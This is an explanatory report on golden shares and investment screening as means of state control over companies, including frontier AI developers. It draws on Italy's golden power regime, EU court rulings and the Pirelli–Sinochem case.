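# Golden shares and investment screening as means of state control over a frontier AI developer

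## What are golden shares and investment screening, and how could one replace the other?

A golden share is a share, usually a single one with little or no economic value, that gives a government vetoes or appointment rights in a company. Investment screening is government review of individual transactions on security grounds, with power to clear, condition, block or undo them. Both give a state a say over a company it does not own. Golden shares spread through Europe in the 1980s and 1990s, as governments sold public enterprises to private investors. Screening laws came later and spread more widely. The European Corporate Governance Institute (ECGI) paper *Golden Shares and New State Capitalism* reports that 24 of the 27 EU member states had one by the end of 2024.

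The choice between golden shares and investment screening now bears on frontier AI developers, which train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Chivers (2026) reported in July 2026 that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was considering giving the US government a 5% stake. Under company law, however, owning 5% of a company is different from having a say in its decisions.

### How a company is controlled

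Shareholders own a company and directors run it. A company's constitution is called its articles of association, and most start-ups in England and Wales adopt the default set in English law, the *Model Articles for Private Companies Limited by Shares*. Under these, the directors manage the business and may use all the company's powers to do so, subject to the articles. An American corporation's charter, or certificate of incorporation, serves much the same purpose as the articles.

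Under the *Companies Act 2006*, shareholders act by passing ordinary resolutions, which need a simple majority, or special resolutions, which need at least 75%. An ordinary resolution is enough to appoint a director. Changing the articles takes a special resolution, as LegalVision's *What is a Special Resolution in England and Wales?* explains, and so does ordering the directors to take or refrain from a specified action. So a holder with just over half the votes chooses the board, and through it decides most things. A holder with just over a quarter cannot run the company but can block changes to the articles. At a meeting, the 75% counts only votes cast, so a smaller holding can also block changes when turnout is low. A 5% holder can normally neither run the company nor block changes. On English rules, a government stake of the size that Chivers reported would bring dividends but no veto,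 unless the shares carried special rights.

Investors can bargain for more control than their votes give them. They often do this through a shareholders' agreement with a list of "reserved matters", which qLegal's *Model Articles of Association* describes as decisions that the directors may take only with shareholders' approval. Such an agreement binds the people who sign it, while a right in the company's articles also binds anyone who buys shares later. British ministers put their special rights in the articles. An answer in Hansard (1987), the record of the UK Parliament, lists twelve privatised companies with shares carrying these rights and states that the terms of each are in the company's articles.

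### How a golden share works

A golden share makes specified decisions reserved powers, meaning that the company may not take them without the state's consent.

A Treasury minister described the usual British golden share in Hansard (1996). One clause capped the holding of any person, or group acting together, at 15% and let the board remove the votes from any excess. Another entrenched the cap, so that changing it required both a shareholders' resolution and the written consent of the special shareholder, the government. The government could also hand the share back at any time for its face value, usually £1. The entrenching clause matters most, because without it shareholders with three quarters of the votes could delete the cap during a takeover bid.

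When the carmaker Jaguar was privatised in August 1984, the Secretary of State took a golden share that carried a veto over changes to the 15% limit but gave ministers no say over what Jaguar built or where. A minister explained in Hansard (1986) that the share was meant to protect Jaguar from unwelcome bids in its first years of independence, and it was due to lapse at the end of 1990.

Other golden shares gave the government wider powers. From 1983 the telecoms group Cable and Wireless needed the government's written consent to wind up voluntarily or make a material disposal of assets, according to Cable & Wireless Communications' share history. Defence companies sometimes had clauses on the nationality of directors or on total foreign ownership. But according to the 1996 answer, the shares carried no votes at general meetings and did not let ministers interfere in day-to-day business.

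There is some evidence that the caps deterred bidders. ECGI cites a 2005 study of British utilities by the consultancy Oxera, which found that buyers acquired all but one of twelve regional electricity companies within two years of the companies' golden shares expiring. Bidders may have had other reasons to buy then, but the timing suggests that the expiry played a part.

A government can hold a golden share in a company it has never owned. ECGI also describes how Austal, Australia's largest defence exporter, arranged in 2025 to give the Australian state information and veto rights over its shipbuilding subsidiary. This precedent is relevant to AI developers, which were built privately.

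### How investment screening works

Screening is a public-law power granted by statute, so the government needs no share in the company and shareholders cannot vote the power away. The UK screens under its National Security and Investment Act 2021. The United States screens through the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews certain transactions by foreign persons. Italy's "golden power" is a statutory right to veto or impose conditions on share purchases and certain corporate decisions.

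The government can use such a power only after a trigger event, meaning a particular transaction or corporate act, most often a purchase of shares or assets. An OECD working paper, *Acquisition- and ownership related policies to safeguard essential security interests*, treats all such powers as policies against risks from acquisition and ownership. That description is fair, since officials examine who will own the company and what the owner could do with it.

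After the trigger event, the government can clear the deal, block it, reverse it or clear it with conditions, which are duties attached to the approval. These conditions are called "prescriptions" in Italian law and "mitigation" in US practice.

Golden shares and investment screening differ in their trigger, reach, duration and enforcement, and screening laws differ from one another in the same four features. The trigger is what activates the state's power, and reach is the range of decisions the power covers. Duration is how long the power lasts, and enforcement is what the state can do when someone ignores it.

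| Feature | Golden share | Investment screening |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The company proposes a decision on the list, or a buyer crosses the cap | A transaction or corporate act that the statute covers |
| Reach | Only the decisions that the articles name, in one company | Any covered deal in any covered company, plus whatever the conditions address |
| Duration | Until the share lapses or the state gives it up | One review, then as long as any conditions run |
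| Enforcement | Company law: loss of votes, or a court action over a breach of the articles | Public law: orders and penalties under the statute, or a contract with the state |

Golden shares have varied a good deal in how long they last. By November 1998 the UK had issued 51 and still held 20, several with no time limit, according to Hansard (1998).

A veto can be hard to enforce. According to qLegal, shareholders in an English company have no automatic right to inspect its records. A state with only a veto may therefore not learn of a forbidden decision until the board has taken it, when the harm may be hard to reverse. In qLegal's example, a director signs a lease without her colleague's agreement, and the outside party can usually hold the company to the contract regardless of the directors' obligations to each other. Similarly, a government could sue over the breach but might still lose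 the asset. Drafters can reduce the problem by adding information rights, as Austal did.

### One company, two events

Calder Blades is an invented English company that makes turbine blades at a single plant. In one version, the state holds a golden share, and the company's articles cap every shareholder at 15% and require the state's consent before the company closes the plant. In the other, there is no golden share, but a screening law covers any purchase of more than 25% of a company in the energy sector.

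First, a foreign engineering group buys 30%. The golden share's cap applies at once, without an investigation. The board can cancel the votes on half the holding, which leaves the group with too few votes to block a special resolution if the other shareholders turn out to vote. The same would happen to a British pension fund that bought the same stake. Even if ministers favour the foreign group, their consent alone does not remove the cap, because shareholders must also vote to change the articles.

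Under the screening law, the purchase triggers a review because it crosses 25%. Officials can ask who is behind the buyer and what it would learn at the plant. They might clear the pension fund, block the engineering group, or let the group buy in on condition that none of its staff see the blade designs. Screening is therefore much more precise than the 15% cap, but a careful buyer can avoid it by staying below the threshold. If the group bought only 20%, it would fall outside this law but still exceed the cap.

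Suppose instead that the existing owners decide to close the plant. The government has nothing to review under the screening law, because ownership has not changed. The golden share lets ministers block the closure, but only because these articles cover closure. A share like the one in Jaguar, which protected only a cap on holdings, would not have given them that power.

### The case for replacing one with the other

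The argument for replacing golden shares with screening is reasonable. Screening doesn't require the state to hold a share or negotiate with each company. One statute covers a whole sector, including firms founded after it passed, and officials can fit the remedy to the buyer. The law firm Keystone Law concludes that the UK's 2021 Act arguably makes golden shares redundant in most circumstances.

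In Verfassungsblog's *The Return of Golden Shares and Global Politics* (2025), Tim Oswald also argues on economic grounds that golden shares are indiscriminate. Investors will probably demand a discount on any company under a state veto, which raises its cost of capital, and the veto deters harmless investors as well as dangerous ones. Screening can target particular countries or buyers. Oswald concedes that strict screening may also raise the cost of capital, so he is arguing only that it does less damage than golden shares.

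The historical record shows that states will give up a golden share when they have another means of control, but it offers much less evidence on whether screening alone is enough. After the EU's Court of Justice ruled against most of the golden shares that came before it between 2000 and 2013, governments had to decide how hard to fight for them. Werner (2017) argues that their reaction depended on whether they had a fallback. When the UK gave up its share in the airport operator BAA, it kept a regulator that capped airport charges and its control over planning permission for runways, according to *Why is the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted?* (Werner 2015). Both are standing powers that the state can use without a sale. Accounts of the fallback differ for the French oil company Elf Aquitaine. ECGI points to an existing screening regime for energy, while Werner's 2015 draft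 points to a merger with TotalFina that made the company too large for a foreign bidder to take over.

The main objection, which the plant closure illustrates, is that a government with only a screening power has to wait until somebody buys or sells something, or takes one of the few corporate decisions that a law such as Italy's also covers. A company with stable owners may go years without triggering a review while its board makes every decision the government cares about.

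Conditions on approval narrow this gap. If the government clears the 30% purchase of Calder Blades on condition that the plant stay open for ten years, it gains a decade of control over closure from one trigger event. The condition must bind the company as well as the buyer, because a 30% shareholder cannot guarantee what the other shareholders will do. CFIUS already uses conditions this extensive. Its 2023 annual report, as summarised by S&P Global (2025), lists mitigation measures that include keeping operations inside the United States, assuring supply to the government and seating a government-approved director. David Plotinsky, a former Justice Department official who worked on foreign investment reviews, told S&P Global that the golden share the US government took in U.S. Steel in 2025 was in many ways close to what CFIUS often does anyway.

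Papadopoulos (2019), in *Avenues in European Company Law to Screen Foreign Direct Investment*, counts lawful golden shares among the ways of screening foreign investors, so the two tools differ in degree. The main remaining difference is timing. Under screening, officials have to think of their conditions while a deal is pending, and they can't impose any on a company that never makes a deal.

### Three aims of state control

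Much of the disagreement about which tool is stronger comes from using "state control" for three separate aims.

One aim is to keep others out. For an AI developer, that would mean preventing a hostile investor from gaining access to the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Golden shares and screening both serve this aim, which was the only aim of Jaguar's golden share.

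A state may also want to steer the company's decisions, such as where it keeps its headquarters, whether it sells a division or, at an AI developer, whether it releases a model. A golden share lets the state veto such decisions, but only on matters listed in the company's articles. If there has been a deal to screen, the state can instead attach conditions to it.

A veto is badly suited to the last aim, compelling action in an emergency. A government can refuse consent to close a steelworks, but that does not supply the coke and iron ore its furnaces need to keep running. The UK faced this problem in 2025. According to Full Fact's *Why is the government in a ‘race against time’*, the Chinese owner of British Steel, Jingye, was reportedly about to close the plant at Scunthorpe. Parliament returned from its Easter recess and passed an emergency law on a Saturday. The law let the business secretary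 direct the company's staff and operations and order raw materials, according to *UK MPs pass emergency bill to rescue troubled British Steel*, on the news site mining.com. Ministers told Parliament on 26 February 2026, in the statement *British Steel* (2026), that the special measures still applied, with officials on site at Scunthorpe and public money going into the company.

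## Why did Italy replace golden shares with golden power, and how does the new regime work?

Italy replaced its golden shares because the EU's Court of Justice ruled against them in 2000 and 2009, and the European Commission was about to take Italy back to court. In March 2012 the government issued Decree-Law 21, which created the golden power. The new power covers any company with strategic assets, whether or not the state ever owned it.

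The Court had objected to vetoes that ministers could use on grounds investors could not predict, but it had never ruled out government vetoes altogether. Italy designed much of golden power to meet that objection.

### Italy's powers in its privatised companies

Decree-Law 332 of 1994 set the terms on which Italy sold its state companies. In defence, transport, telecommunications, energy and other public services, a company had to write "special powers" for the Treasury minister into its articles before the state gave up control. The minister could refuse any buyer who wanted 5% or more of the voting shares, and any voting pact among shareholders who held that much together. The minister could also appoint a director and veto a decision to dissolve the company, merge it, sell its business, change its purpose or move its head office abroad. These powers worked like a golden share, and lawyers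 usually call them one, although they did not depend on the Treasury keeping a particular share. The oil and gas company ENI and the phone company Telecom Italia (TIM) both had them in their articles.

The minister had to take account of national economic and industrial policy when using the powers, so investors had very little idea of when to expect a refusal. Italy offered little defence in case C-58/99, and in May 2000 the Court of Justice held that the powers over ENI and Telecom Italia broke EU rules on the free movement of capital and the freedom to set up a business in another member state.

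Italy kept the powers but rewrote the grounds for using them. From the end of 2003 buyers no longer needed the minister's approval, but the minister could object to a purchase within ten days. A decree of June 2004 listed the dangers that would justify an objection, such as a shortage of fuel, a break in an essential public service or a threat to national defence. In case C-326/07, decided in March 2009, the Court held that the list was still too vague because it named general interests without describing the circumstances in which the minister would act or linking each danger to a particular power. Someone buying 5% of the electricity company Enel could see that ministers cared about energy supply, but not what about the purchase might endanger it.

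By late 2011 the Commission had decided to go back to the Court. The preamble to Decree-Law 21 cites that infringement procedure as a reason for acting urgently.

### What the Court of Justice accepts

A golden share can restrict the movement of capital even if it treats domestic and foreign investors alike, because it discourages people from buying the shares. Gasperi, Opromolla and colleagues (2026), in *Italy Trends and Developments*, summarise the Court's four conditions for allowing such restrictions. A measure must not discriminate, must serve a general interest such as public order, security or health, must be suited to that aim, and must go no further than the aim requires. The golden share rulings made the last condition more concrete by requiring that investors be able to tell in advance when the state will intervene and to challenge the intervention in court.

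Belgium's scheme met the test in case C-503/99, decided in June 2002. The state held golden shares in the pipeline company SNTC and the gas supplier Distrigaz. The companies had to notify the energy minister before selling, pledging or changing the use of strategic assets such as pipelines, and the minister could object if this harmed the national interest in energy. Government representatives on the boards could also challenge decisions that conflicted with energy policy. The Court accepted the scheme because it did not require prior approval and it limited the state's power to object. The state had to object within strict time limits and give written reasons that a court could review. The minister could intervene only in decisions about particular assets, and only when energy policy was under threat.

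On the same day, the Court ruled against Portugal and France. Portuguese law, in case C-367/98, openly discriminated against foreign investors by allowing the government to cap their holdings in privatised companies. It also required anyone acquiring more than 10% to get ministerial permission. Portugal argued that this helped it to choose strategic partners and strengthen its markets, but the Court held that such economic aims cannot justify a restriction.

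France had a better reason for its golden share in Elf Aquitaine, which was meant to protect oil supplies in a crisis, and the Court accepted that aim in case C-483/99. But any investor whose holding passed a tenth, a fifth or a third of the company needed the minister's approval, and the decree contained no criteria for giving or refusing it. The Court held that such wide discretion went beyond what the aim required.

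In case C-98/01, decided in May 2003, the British government defended its special share in the airport operator BAA, which imposed the usual 15% cap and required consent for the sale of certain airports. It argued that these were ordinary company-law provisions of the kind that private shareholders might agree among themselves. The Court disagreed because the state had used its own authority to put them in the articles. The UK had offered no security justification as an alternative. So moving a veto from a statute into a company's articles does not take it outside EU law.

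Belgium and France were both protecting energy supplies, so the different outcomes came from the design of their powers. The Belgian minister could block certain decisions about pipelines, while the French minister could turn away shareholders for any reason. The Belgian scheme passed even though it was a golden share, and a screening law with vague criteria could fail for the same reason as the French decree. This complicates the claim that golden shares are indiscriminate and screening is precise.

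### How golden power works

Decree-Law 21 applies several of the Belgian features to whole sectors of the economy. Its main powers are in three articles, which the prime minister's office (Presidenza del Consiglio dei ministri) sets out in its report to Parliament for 2025, *Relazione annuale alle Camere in materia di poteri speciali sugli assetti societari* (2026).

Article 1 covers defence and national security. If a transaction threatens serious harm to those interests, the government can attach conditions to a share purchase, oppose it, or veto a company resolution. In October 2025, for example, the government imposed conditions on the Finnish company Scanfil's purchase of a group of Italian electronics firms that supply defence customers. The article applies to every buyer, including Italian ones.

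Article 1-bis, added in 2019, covers 5G mobile networks. It extended golden power for the first time to service contracts that involve no change in a company's ownership. Since 2022 network operators have had to file an annual plan of the 5G equipment and services they intend to buy, which the government approves with or without conditions. The government can add other technologies that matter for cybersecurity, including cloud services. Annual filing partly solves the main problem with screening, which is that officials have to wait for a deal.

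Article 2 originally covered energy, transport and communications. In 2020 Italy extended it to the sectors listed in the EU's 2019 screening regulation, including AI, robotics, semiconductors, data, health, food and finance. Most filings now come under this article.

| | Article 1 | Article 1-bis | Article 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sector | Defence and national security | 5G and related technology | Energy, transport, communications, finance, AI and other technologies |
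| Trigger | Share purchases and company resolutions | A plan to buy equipment or services | Share purchases and company resolutions |
| Who is covered | All buyers | Network operators | Non-EU buyers; EU and Italian buyers in some sectors |
| Filings in 2025 | 154 | 26 | 723 |
| Conditions imposed in 2025 | 14 | 15 | 15 |
| Refusals in 2025 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

#### Share purchases

Under Article 2, an investor from outside the EU must file when it acquires control of a company with strategic assets. It must also file when it reaches 10% of the capital or votes in a deal worth at least €1 million, and again at 15%, 20%, 25% and 50%. In listed defence companies, the filing duty under Article 1 starts at 3%.

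At first, Article 2 mostly did not cover buyers from the EU. In 2020 Italy extended it to EU investors who acquire control, as Andersen's *Approfondimento Golden power* (2026) explains. Cleary Gottlieb's *Italian FDI, When the Government May Rewrite Corporate Governance* (2023) describes the rules in force since January 2023. In communications, energy, transport, health, food and finance, EU and Italian buyers also need clearance to acquire control. In the remaining sectors, including advanced technologies such as AI, only buyers from outside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) have to file.

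So if an Italian AI developer did no defence work, a French company could buy it without a review under Article 2, but an American company could not. The American company could not avoid the review by buying through a Dutch subsidiary, because the law treats European subsidiaries of outside investors as outside investors. In 2023, the government vetoed the sale of an Italian AI company to a Dutch buyer, reportedly because of the buyer's links to Russia.

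#### Company resolutions

Golden power also applies to resolutions and other acts that change the ownership, control, availability or use of strategic assets. These include mergers, demergers, capital increases, sales of a business unit and changes to the company's articles or purpose. A company can therefore need clearance even when no shareholder has sold shares. In 2023 the government treated the renewal of a shareholders' agreement at the tyre maker Pirelli as a trigger for golden power.

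The government has also used golden power to stop technology from leaving Italy. In October 2024 it vetoed a planned joint venture in China between Manta Aircraft, an Italian start-up, and Shenyang Aviation Industry Group to develop and build two civilian prototypes of Manta's aircraft. In June 2025 the regional administrative court of Lazio, where companies challenge golden power decisions, upheld the veto, and Manta appealed. Manta had complained that the law treated a start-up like a large company, but the court answered that the harm a project could do to the state mattered more than the size of the firm. By that reasoning, being small would not exempt an AI company that planned to transfer its model weights to a foreign joint venture.

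The courts have also limited what counts as a trigger. Cedacri, an Italian company whose shares secured its bonds, had extended the pledge over those shares while the owner kept the voting rights. The government imposed conditions in July 2023, but the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, annulled them in December 2025. It held that such a pledge does not change who controls the company unless the borrower defaults, and that officials must read the list of triggers strictly. In the Manta case, the Lazio court similarly described golden power as a way to stop individual acts that conflict with vital state interests. Day-to-day management therefore stays outside the power unless a decision affects strategic assets in one of the listed ways or an earlier condition already covers it.

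#### From filing to decision

The company or the buyer notifies the prime minister's office of the deal. A coordination group of officials from the relevant ministries examines it and can question outsiders. For instance, when an investment company wanted to buy the aviation electronics maker Logic in 2025, the group consulted the defence company Leonardo. If its members all agree that the government need not act, and the parties do not object, the group can clear the deal itself. Only the Council of Ministers, the Italian cabinet, can impose conditions or refuse the deal.

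The government has 45 days to decide under Articles 1 and 2, but this period is suspended while officials wait for information. For 5G plans it has 30 days, which it can extend. If the deadline passes without a decision, the deal can go ahead. According to the Presidenza del Consiglio dei ministri, however, the government issued an express decision in every case in 2025. Companies that are unsure whether the law applies can ask in advance through pre-notification, which takes up to 30 days.

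In 2025 the conditions the government imposed under Articles 1 and 2 most often required companies to secure supplies, protect know-how or keep strategic activities going (19% each). Another 16% required periodic reports to the authorities, 9% concerned research and development, and 6% required changes to a company's organisation or governance. Many conditions start as promises that the parties offer during the review.

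Some conditions have a looser connection with security. When the Turkish company Arçelik combined with Whirlpool's European business in 2023, the government reportedly imposed conditions to protect production and therefore jobs. Cleary Gottlieb comments that conditions on employment or the environment appear to go beyond pure national security. Such conditions are also closer to the economic aims that the Court of Justice rejected in the Portuguese case.

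Conditions can last for years. The government imposed conditions on TIM in October 2017, after the French media group Vivendi became its dominant shareholder, and they were still in force in August 2025. That month the government approved the planned sale of TIM's subsidiary Sparkle, subject to conditions. It also used the review to revise the 2017 ones, with a committee of officials to monitor them.

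#### Penalties

Acts that breach the golden power rules are void. The government can also impose a fine of up to twice the transaction's value, with a minimum of 1% of the companies' combined annual turnover. Buyers who break the rules lose their voting rights and may have to sell their shares.

The filing duty was wide enough to cover the change at TIM when Vivendi took its stake, and in 2018 the government fined TIM €74.3 million for failing to report it. The Lazio court upheld the fine in May 2025, noting that Vivendi had been able to elect two thirds of the board and set the company's strategy. TIM has appealed to the Council of State. With Alpi Aviation, a military drone maker, the government reversed the deal instead of imposing a fine. According to Ashurst's *Italian FDI control*, a buyer, Mars, had acquired 75% of the company in 2018 without a filing, and in March 2022 ministers ordered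 it to transfer the shares within a year.

Reversing the sale of a drone maker puts its factory and staff under other owners, but the buyer may already have taken technical knowledge. The problem would be worse for an AI developer, because a buyer with four years' access to the model weights could keep a copy.

### How often the government intervenes

Companies filed 8 notifications in 2014 and 83 in 2019. The number then rose to 342 in 2020, 496 in 2021 and 608 in 2022, as Italy extended the regime to more sectors and buyers. In 2025 the Presidenza del Consiglio dei ministri received 903 notifications and 178 pre-notifications. Their total, 1,081, was the first to pass 1,000. Share purchases made up 57% of the notifications and company resolutions about 17%, a figure calculated by subtracting the report's other categories from the total.

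Of the 903 notifications, 443 fell outside the law. The government cleared 404 without using its powers and approved six 5G plans without conditions. It imposed conditions in 44 cases and refused two. The remaining four were incomplete or withdrawn. The government intervened in about 5% of all notifications, or 9% of transactions to which the law applied.

One of the refusals involved an investor from an allied country. Nuburu, an American company, wanted to acquire 70% of Tekne, an Italian maker of industrial and military vehicles, through a Luxembourg entity. Ministers refused in August 2025 because they thought no conditions could adequately protect military supplies.

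AI accounted for 3.5% of the 2025 notifications involving strategic assets, compared with 28.3% for defence and public order. A low rate of intervention could mean that most deals are harmless, or that companies file out of caution. The 443 unnecessary filings suggest that caution explains much of the low rate. The figures leave out deals that investors abandoned or restructured before filing, so golden power probably has a larger effect than the number of interventions implies.

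### UniCredit's bid for Banco BPM

The most controversial use of golden power so far involved two Italian banks. In late 2024 UniCredit offered its own shares in exchange for all the shares of Banco BPM, a smaller rival. Because Article 2 covers acquisitions of control in finance even when the buyer is Italian, UniCredit needed clearance. The government gave it on 18 April 2025 with four main conditions:

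- UniCredit had to maintain the ratio of loans to deposits in Italy for five years.
- It could not reduce the two banks' existing portfolio of project finance (loans to large projects), and this condition had no end date.
- It had to keep up the proportion of Italian securities held by Anima, a fund manager owned by Banco BPM, and support Anima's development.
- It had to end its business in Russia within nine months.

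UniCredit challenged the decree, and the Lazio court ruled on 12 July 2025. Il Sole 24 Ore's *UniCredit and Banco BPM under special observation awaiting ops decisions* reported that the court had annulled two of the four conditions. The prime minister's office (Presidenza del Consiglio dei ministri), quoting the judgment at length, describes a narrower ruling. It says the court accepted the conditions on lending and project finance in principle and objected only to their duration, because the government had not justified the five-year term for lending and had set no time limit for project finance. On this reading, the government could impose both conditions again after a proper assessment. The office was a party to the case, but the quotations support its reading.

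The court also held that the government may use golden power in a merger only if there is a threat to a vital interest of the state, no ordinary legal instrument could deal with it, and the measure is suitable and proportionate. Purely economic reasons are not enough. But the court held that the government may protect national security by setting conditions on a financial deal, and that national savings and credit to households and small firms can be strategic.

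The European Commission disagreed and opened two procedures, one of which concerned the bid itself. The Commission has exclusive power to review large mergers in the EU, and member states may intervene in them only to protect legitimate interests such as public security. In July 2025 the Commission sent Italy a preliminary warning over the decree (Stolton and Sirletti, 2025, *EU warns Italy over meddling in UniCredit's Banco BPM takeover*). If it confirmed its view, it could order Italy to revoke the decree. UniCredit dropped the bid later that month.

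The other procedure is about the golden power law in general. On 21 November 2025 the Commission sent Italy a letter of formal notice, the first step in an infringement case, and gave it two months to reply. According to Eunews (2025), the Commission objected that the law allows interventions on economic grounds and overlaps with the European Central Bank's exclusive powers to supervise banks. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Golden power, EU opens infringement proceedings against Italy* quotes a Commission spokeswoman as saying that the procedure "is not aimed at any specific case". Italy's economy minister, Giancarlo Giorgetti, had argued that financial security is a matter for member states alone. This is the central issue, because the ban on intervening for economic reasons loses most of its force if a government can define security to include the supply of credit.

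Italy changed the law in January 2026. *Reforming the Italian FDI regime*, by D'Amario, Valoti and Lobaccaro, and Ropes & Gray's *Golden Power 2026* both describe Law 4 of 2026 as a response to the infringement case. But Andersen describes the law's changes as a way to make golden power more effective in banking, finance and insurance, which the Commission had not asked for. If the Commission is not satisfied, its next step is a reasoned opinion, after which it can take Italy to the Court of Justice.

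UniCredit withdrew its Italian appeal on 9 April 2026, and the Council of State closed the proceedings on 28 May without ruling on the conditions.

The other recent judgments suggest that companies are less likely to win if they dispute the Italian government's assessment of the threat. Cedacri won because its transaction was not a trigger event, and UniCredit won in part because the government had not justified how long its conditions would last. TIM and Manta, which did dispute the assessment, have so far lost. In opinions of May 2025 on TIM's case, the Council of State said that judges may check the procedure and look for obviously irrational decisions or errors of fact, but may not replace the government's judgment with their own. Assonime, the association of Italian companies, wants firmer limits on the government. The proposals in its *Documento programmatico Golden Power 2025* (2025)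 include exempting domestic and intra-EU deals from Article 2 and requiring the government to give fuller reasons.

### Xella and the new EU regulation

The Court of Justice has ruled on a screening law that applied to buyers inside the EU. In case C-106/22, decided in July 2023, the Hungarian company Xella wanted to buy a local firm that quarried gravel, sand and clay. Xella belonged to a German group with a parent company in Bermuda. The Hungarian government blocked the purchase to protect supplies to the construction industry, although the quarry produced about 0.5% of the country's output and already sold most of it to Xella.

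The Court held that the EU's 2019 screening regulation did not cover the deal, because the buyer was an EU company and there was no sign that the parties were trying to evade the rules. Hungary therefore had to satisfy the ordinary test for restrictions on freedom of establishment, under which a government can invoke public security only against a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society. Hungary failed the test because protecting local supplies of gravel did not meet that standard.

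Italian judges don't regard *Xella* as a threat to golden power as a whole. In the TIM case, the Lazio court distinguished telecommunications from quarrying and held that golden power in communications is in principle compatible with EU law. That seems right, since losing a national phone network would harm far more people than losing one quarry. The lending conditions imposed on UniCredit look harder to defend, while the requirement that it leave Russia is more clearly connected with security. An AI developer whose models the armed forces use would probably be an easier case for the government than either bank.

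The EU has since replaced its 2019 screening regulation with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1386* (2026), which requires every member state to screen foreign investment in a minimum list of sectors. It will apply in full from 17 January 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *New EU Regulation on the screening of foreign investments* (2026). Investors in those sectors will need authorisation before they complete a deal, and an initial review may take at most 45 days. The regulation creates no central EU screening authority, as Jones Day's *Foreign Investment Screening in the EU* (2026) notes, so each government will still make its own decisions.

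The new rules close the gap that *Xella* exposed by covering purchases made by EU companies under foreign control, such as Xella. They exclude other EU investors, so a bid like UniCredit's would fall outside the regulation, and Italy would still have to defend any conditions under the EU treaties. Even for deals the regulation covers, its recitals repeat the requirement of a genuine and sufficiently serious threat.

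The minimum list covers only some AI. The recitals refer to companies that research or develop "certain artificial intelligence technologies". The Presidenza del Consiglio dei ministri's summary of the December 2025 political agreement on the text mentions a particular focus on general-purpose AI relevant to space or defence. Member states may screen more widely, as Italy already does. The recitals justify prior authorisation on the ground that an investor may gain irreversible access to sensitive information or critical technology once a deal is complete, which would be true of model weights.

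The regulation also affects governments outside the EU that hold golden shares. When a foreign government controls an investor, member states must notify one another and the Commission of the investor's deals in the listed sectors. The recitals name golden shares among the possible signs of such control. If the US government took a golden share in an American AI developer, European officials could treat the developer as state-controlled when it tried to buy a European company.

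## What did golden power achieve against Sinochem at Pirelli?

In June 2023 the Italian government used golden power to stop Sinochem, a Chinese state-owned chemicals group, from choosing the chief executive of the tyre maker Pirelli. Sinochem was Pirelli's largest shareholder, and the government had no golden share in the company. In April 2026 the government also limited Sinochem to three candidates for a board of 15. By November 2026 Sinochem had sold shares, cutting its stake from 34.1% to about 13.7%.

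The government clearly caused the change of chief executive. The share sales are harder to attribute to the government, because American rules on connected vehicles also gave Pirelli's owners a commercial reason to reduce Chinese influence.

### Pirelli's owners and their pact

ChemChina, another Chinese state company, took control of Pirelli in 2015 through a public offer to its shareholders. Pirelli then left the Milan stock exchange and returned in 2017, according to Calcio e Finanza's *Strnad compra il 14% di Pirelli e Tronchetti Provera torna primo azionista* (2026). ChemChina later came under Sinochem, which answers to SASAC, the commission that oversees China's state companies. Sinochem holds its stake through a subsidiary, China National Tire & Rubber Corporation (CNRC), and an Italian company, Marco Polo International Italy, according to Pirelli's *Relazione sul Governo Societario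 e gli Assetti Proprietari* (2026). The main Italian shareholder is Camfin, the investment company of Marco Tronchetti Provera, who has led Pirelli since 1992.

The two sides shared power under a shareholders' pact, which they signed in August 2019 and agreed in May 2022 to renew for three years. European Rubber Journal reported that, under the renewal, Giorgio Luca Bruno would become chief executive in spring 2023 and Camfin would name three directors instead of four. Tronchetti Provera would stay on as executive vice chairman until spring 2026.

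CNRC notified the government of the renewal, and the review began on 6 March 2023, according to Pirelli. The pact came into force on 19 May, but its terms could not take effect until the review ended. Some of the trade press missed this, and Tyrepress' *Correction* (2023) withdrew a story saying that Bruno had already taken over.

The renewal was not obviously open to review. Ashurst pointed out that renewing a pact without changing who controls the company is not, in principle, a transaction that the government can review. Cleary Gottlieb inferred that the government treated this renewal as affecting control. The same firm noted that golden power had not covered Pirelli's sensor technology when the two sides first made their pact. The renewal therefore let the government review an arrangement that had been outside its powers when it began.

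### The 2023 conditions

The technology in question was Cyber Tyre, a system of sensors inside a tyre that collect data as the vehicle moves. According to the Italian Government's *‘Golden power’ for Pirelli* (2023), the sensors can record road layouts, locations and the state of infrastructure. Computers can then use the data to build detailed digital models of cities and roads. Ministers feared that misuse could expose drivers' private data and pass on information relevant to security.

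Cleary Gottlieb doubted that data and sensors were central to Pirelli's business, which is mainly tyres, and concluded that the government will intervene over a minor asset if it has industrial-policy or geopolitical reasons to. Many of the government's conditions concerned the running of the whole company, which supports that reading.

Pirelli (2023) listed the conditions two days after receiving them. They changed the balance of power in four main ways:

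- Camfin, not Sinochem, would choose the chief executive, and only Camfin's directors could hold executive powers.
- Camfin would name four of the 12 directors on the list that the two shareholders put forward together.
- On strategic assets and the appointment or removal of key managers, only the chief executive could make proposals, and the board could overrule him only with four fifths of its members.
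- CNRC could not direct Pirelli's strategy, budget, research, financing or acquisitions.

Camfin's fourth board seat gave its directors the power to block a vote to overrule the chief executive, provided they voted together. The four-fifths rule requires 12 votes on a board of 15 to overrule him, so the other 11 directors are one vote short. Under the pact signed in 2022, Camfin would have had three directors, and the other 12 could have overruled him.

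In an unusual use of state power, the government gave the veto to a private shareholder whose interests matched its own for the time being. Under a golden share, ministers would have held the veto themselves. The arrangement spared officials from judging each business decision, but it worked only because Pirelli had a suitable Italian shareholder.

Other conditions restricted access to information. Pirelli had to refuse requests from companies under SASAC for protected technology, direct access to its management software, or any data from Cyber Tyre. It could not move its computer systems to infrastructure outside Europe's legal jurisdiction or under Chinese state management. It also had to set up a separate security unit and report to the industry ministry every year on its compliance. A yearly report is a reasonable check on a board's conduct, but it would come too late to stop someone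 from copying an AI developer's model weights.

The owners complied quickly, and Pirelli published an amended pact within five days of receiving the decree, according to Pirelli's *Shareholder Agreements* (2023). Andrea Casaluci became chief executive in August on Camfin's proposal, and Bruno left with €3.8 million, including payment for a two-year non-compete agreement, according to 9colonne.

Sinochem still had considerable influence. Its executive Jiao Jian became Pirelli's chairman, and eight of the 15 directors came from the Chinese side. Because of the government's intervention, however, this majority did not give Sinochem the power to run the company.

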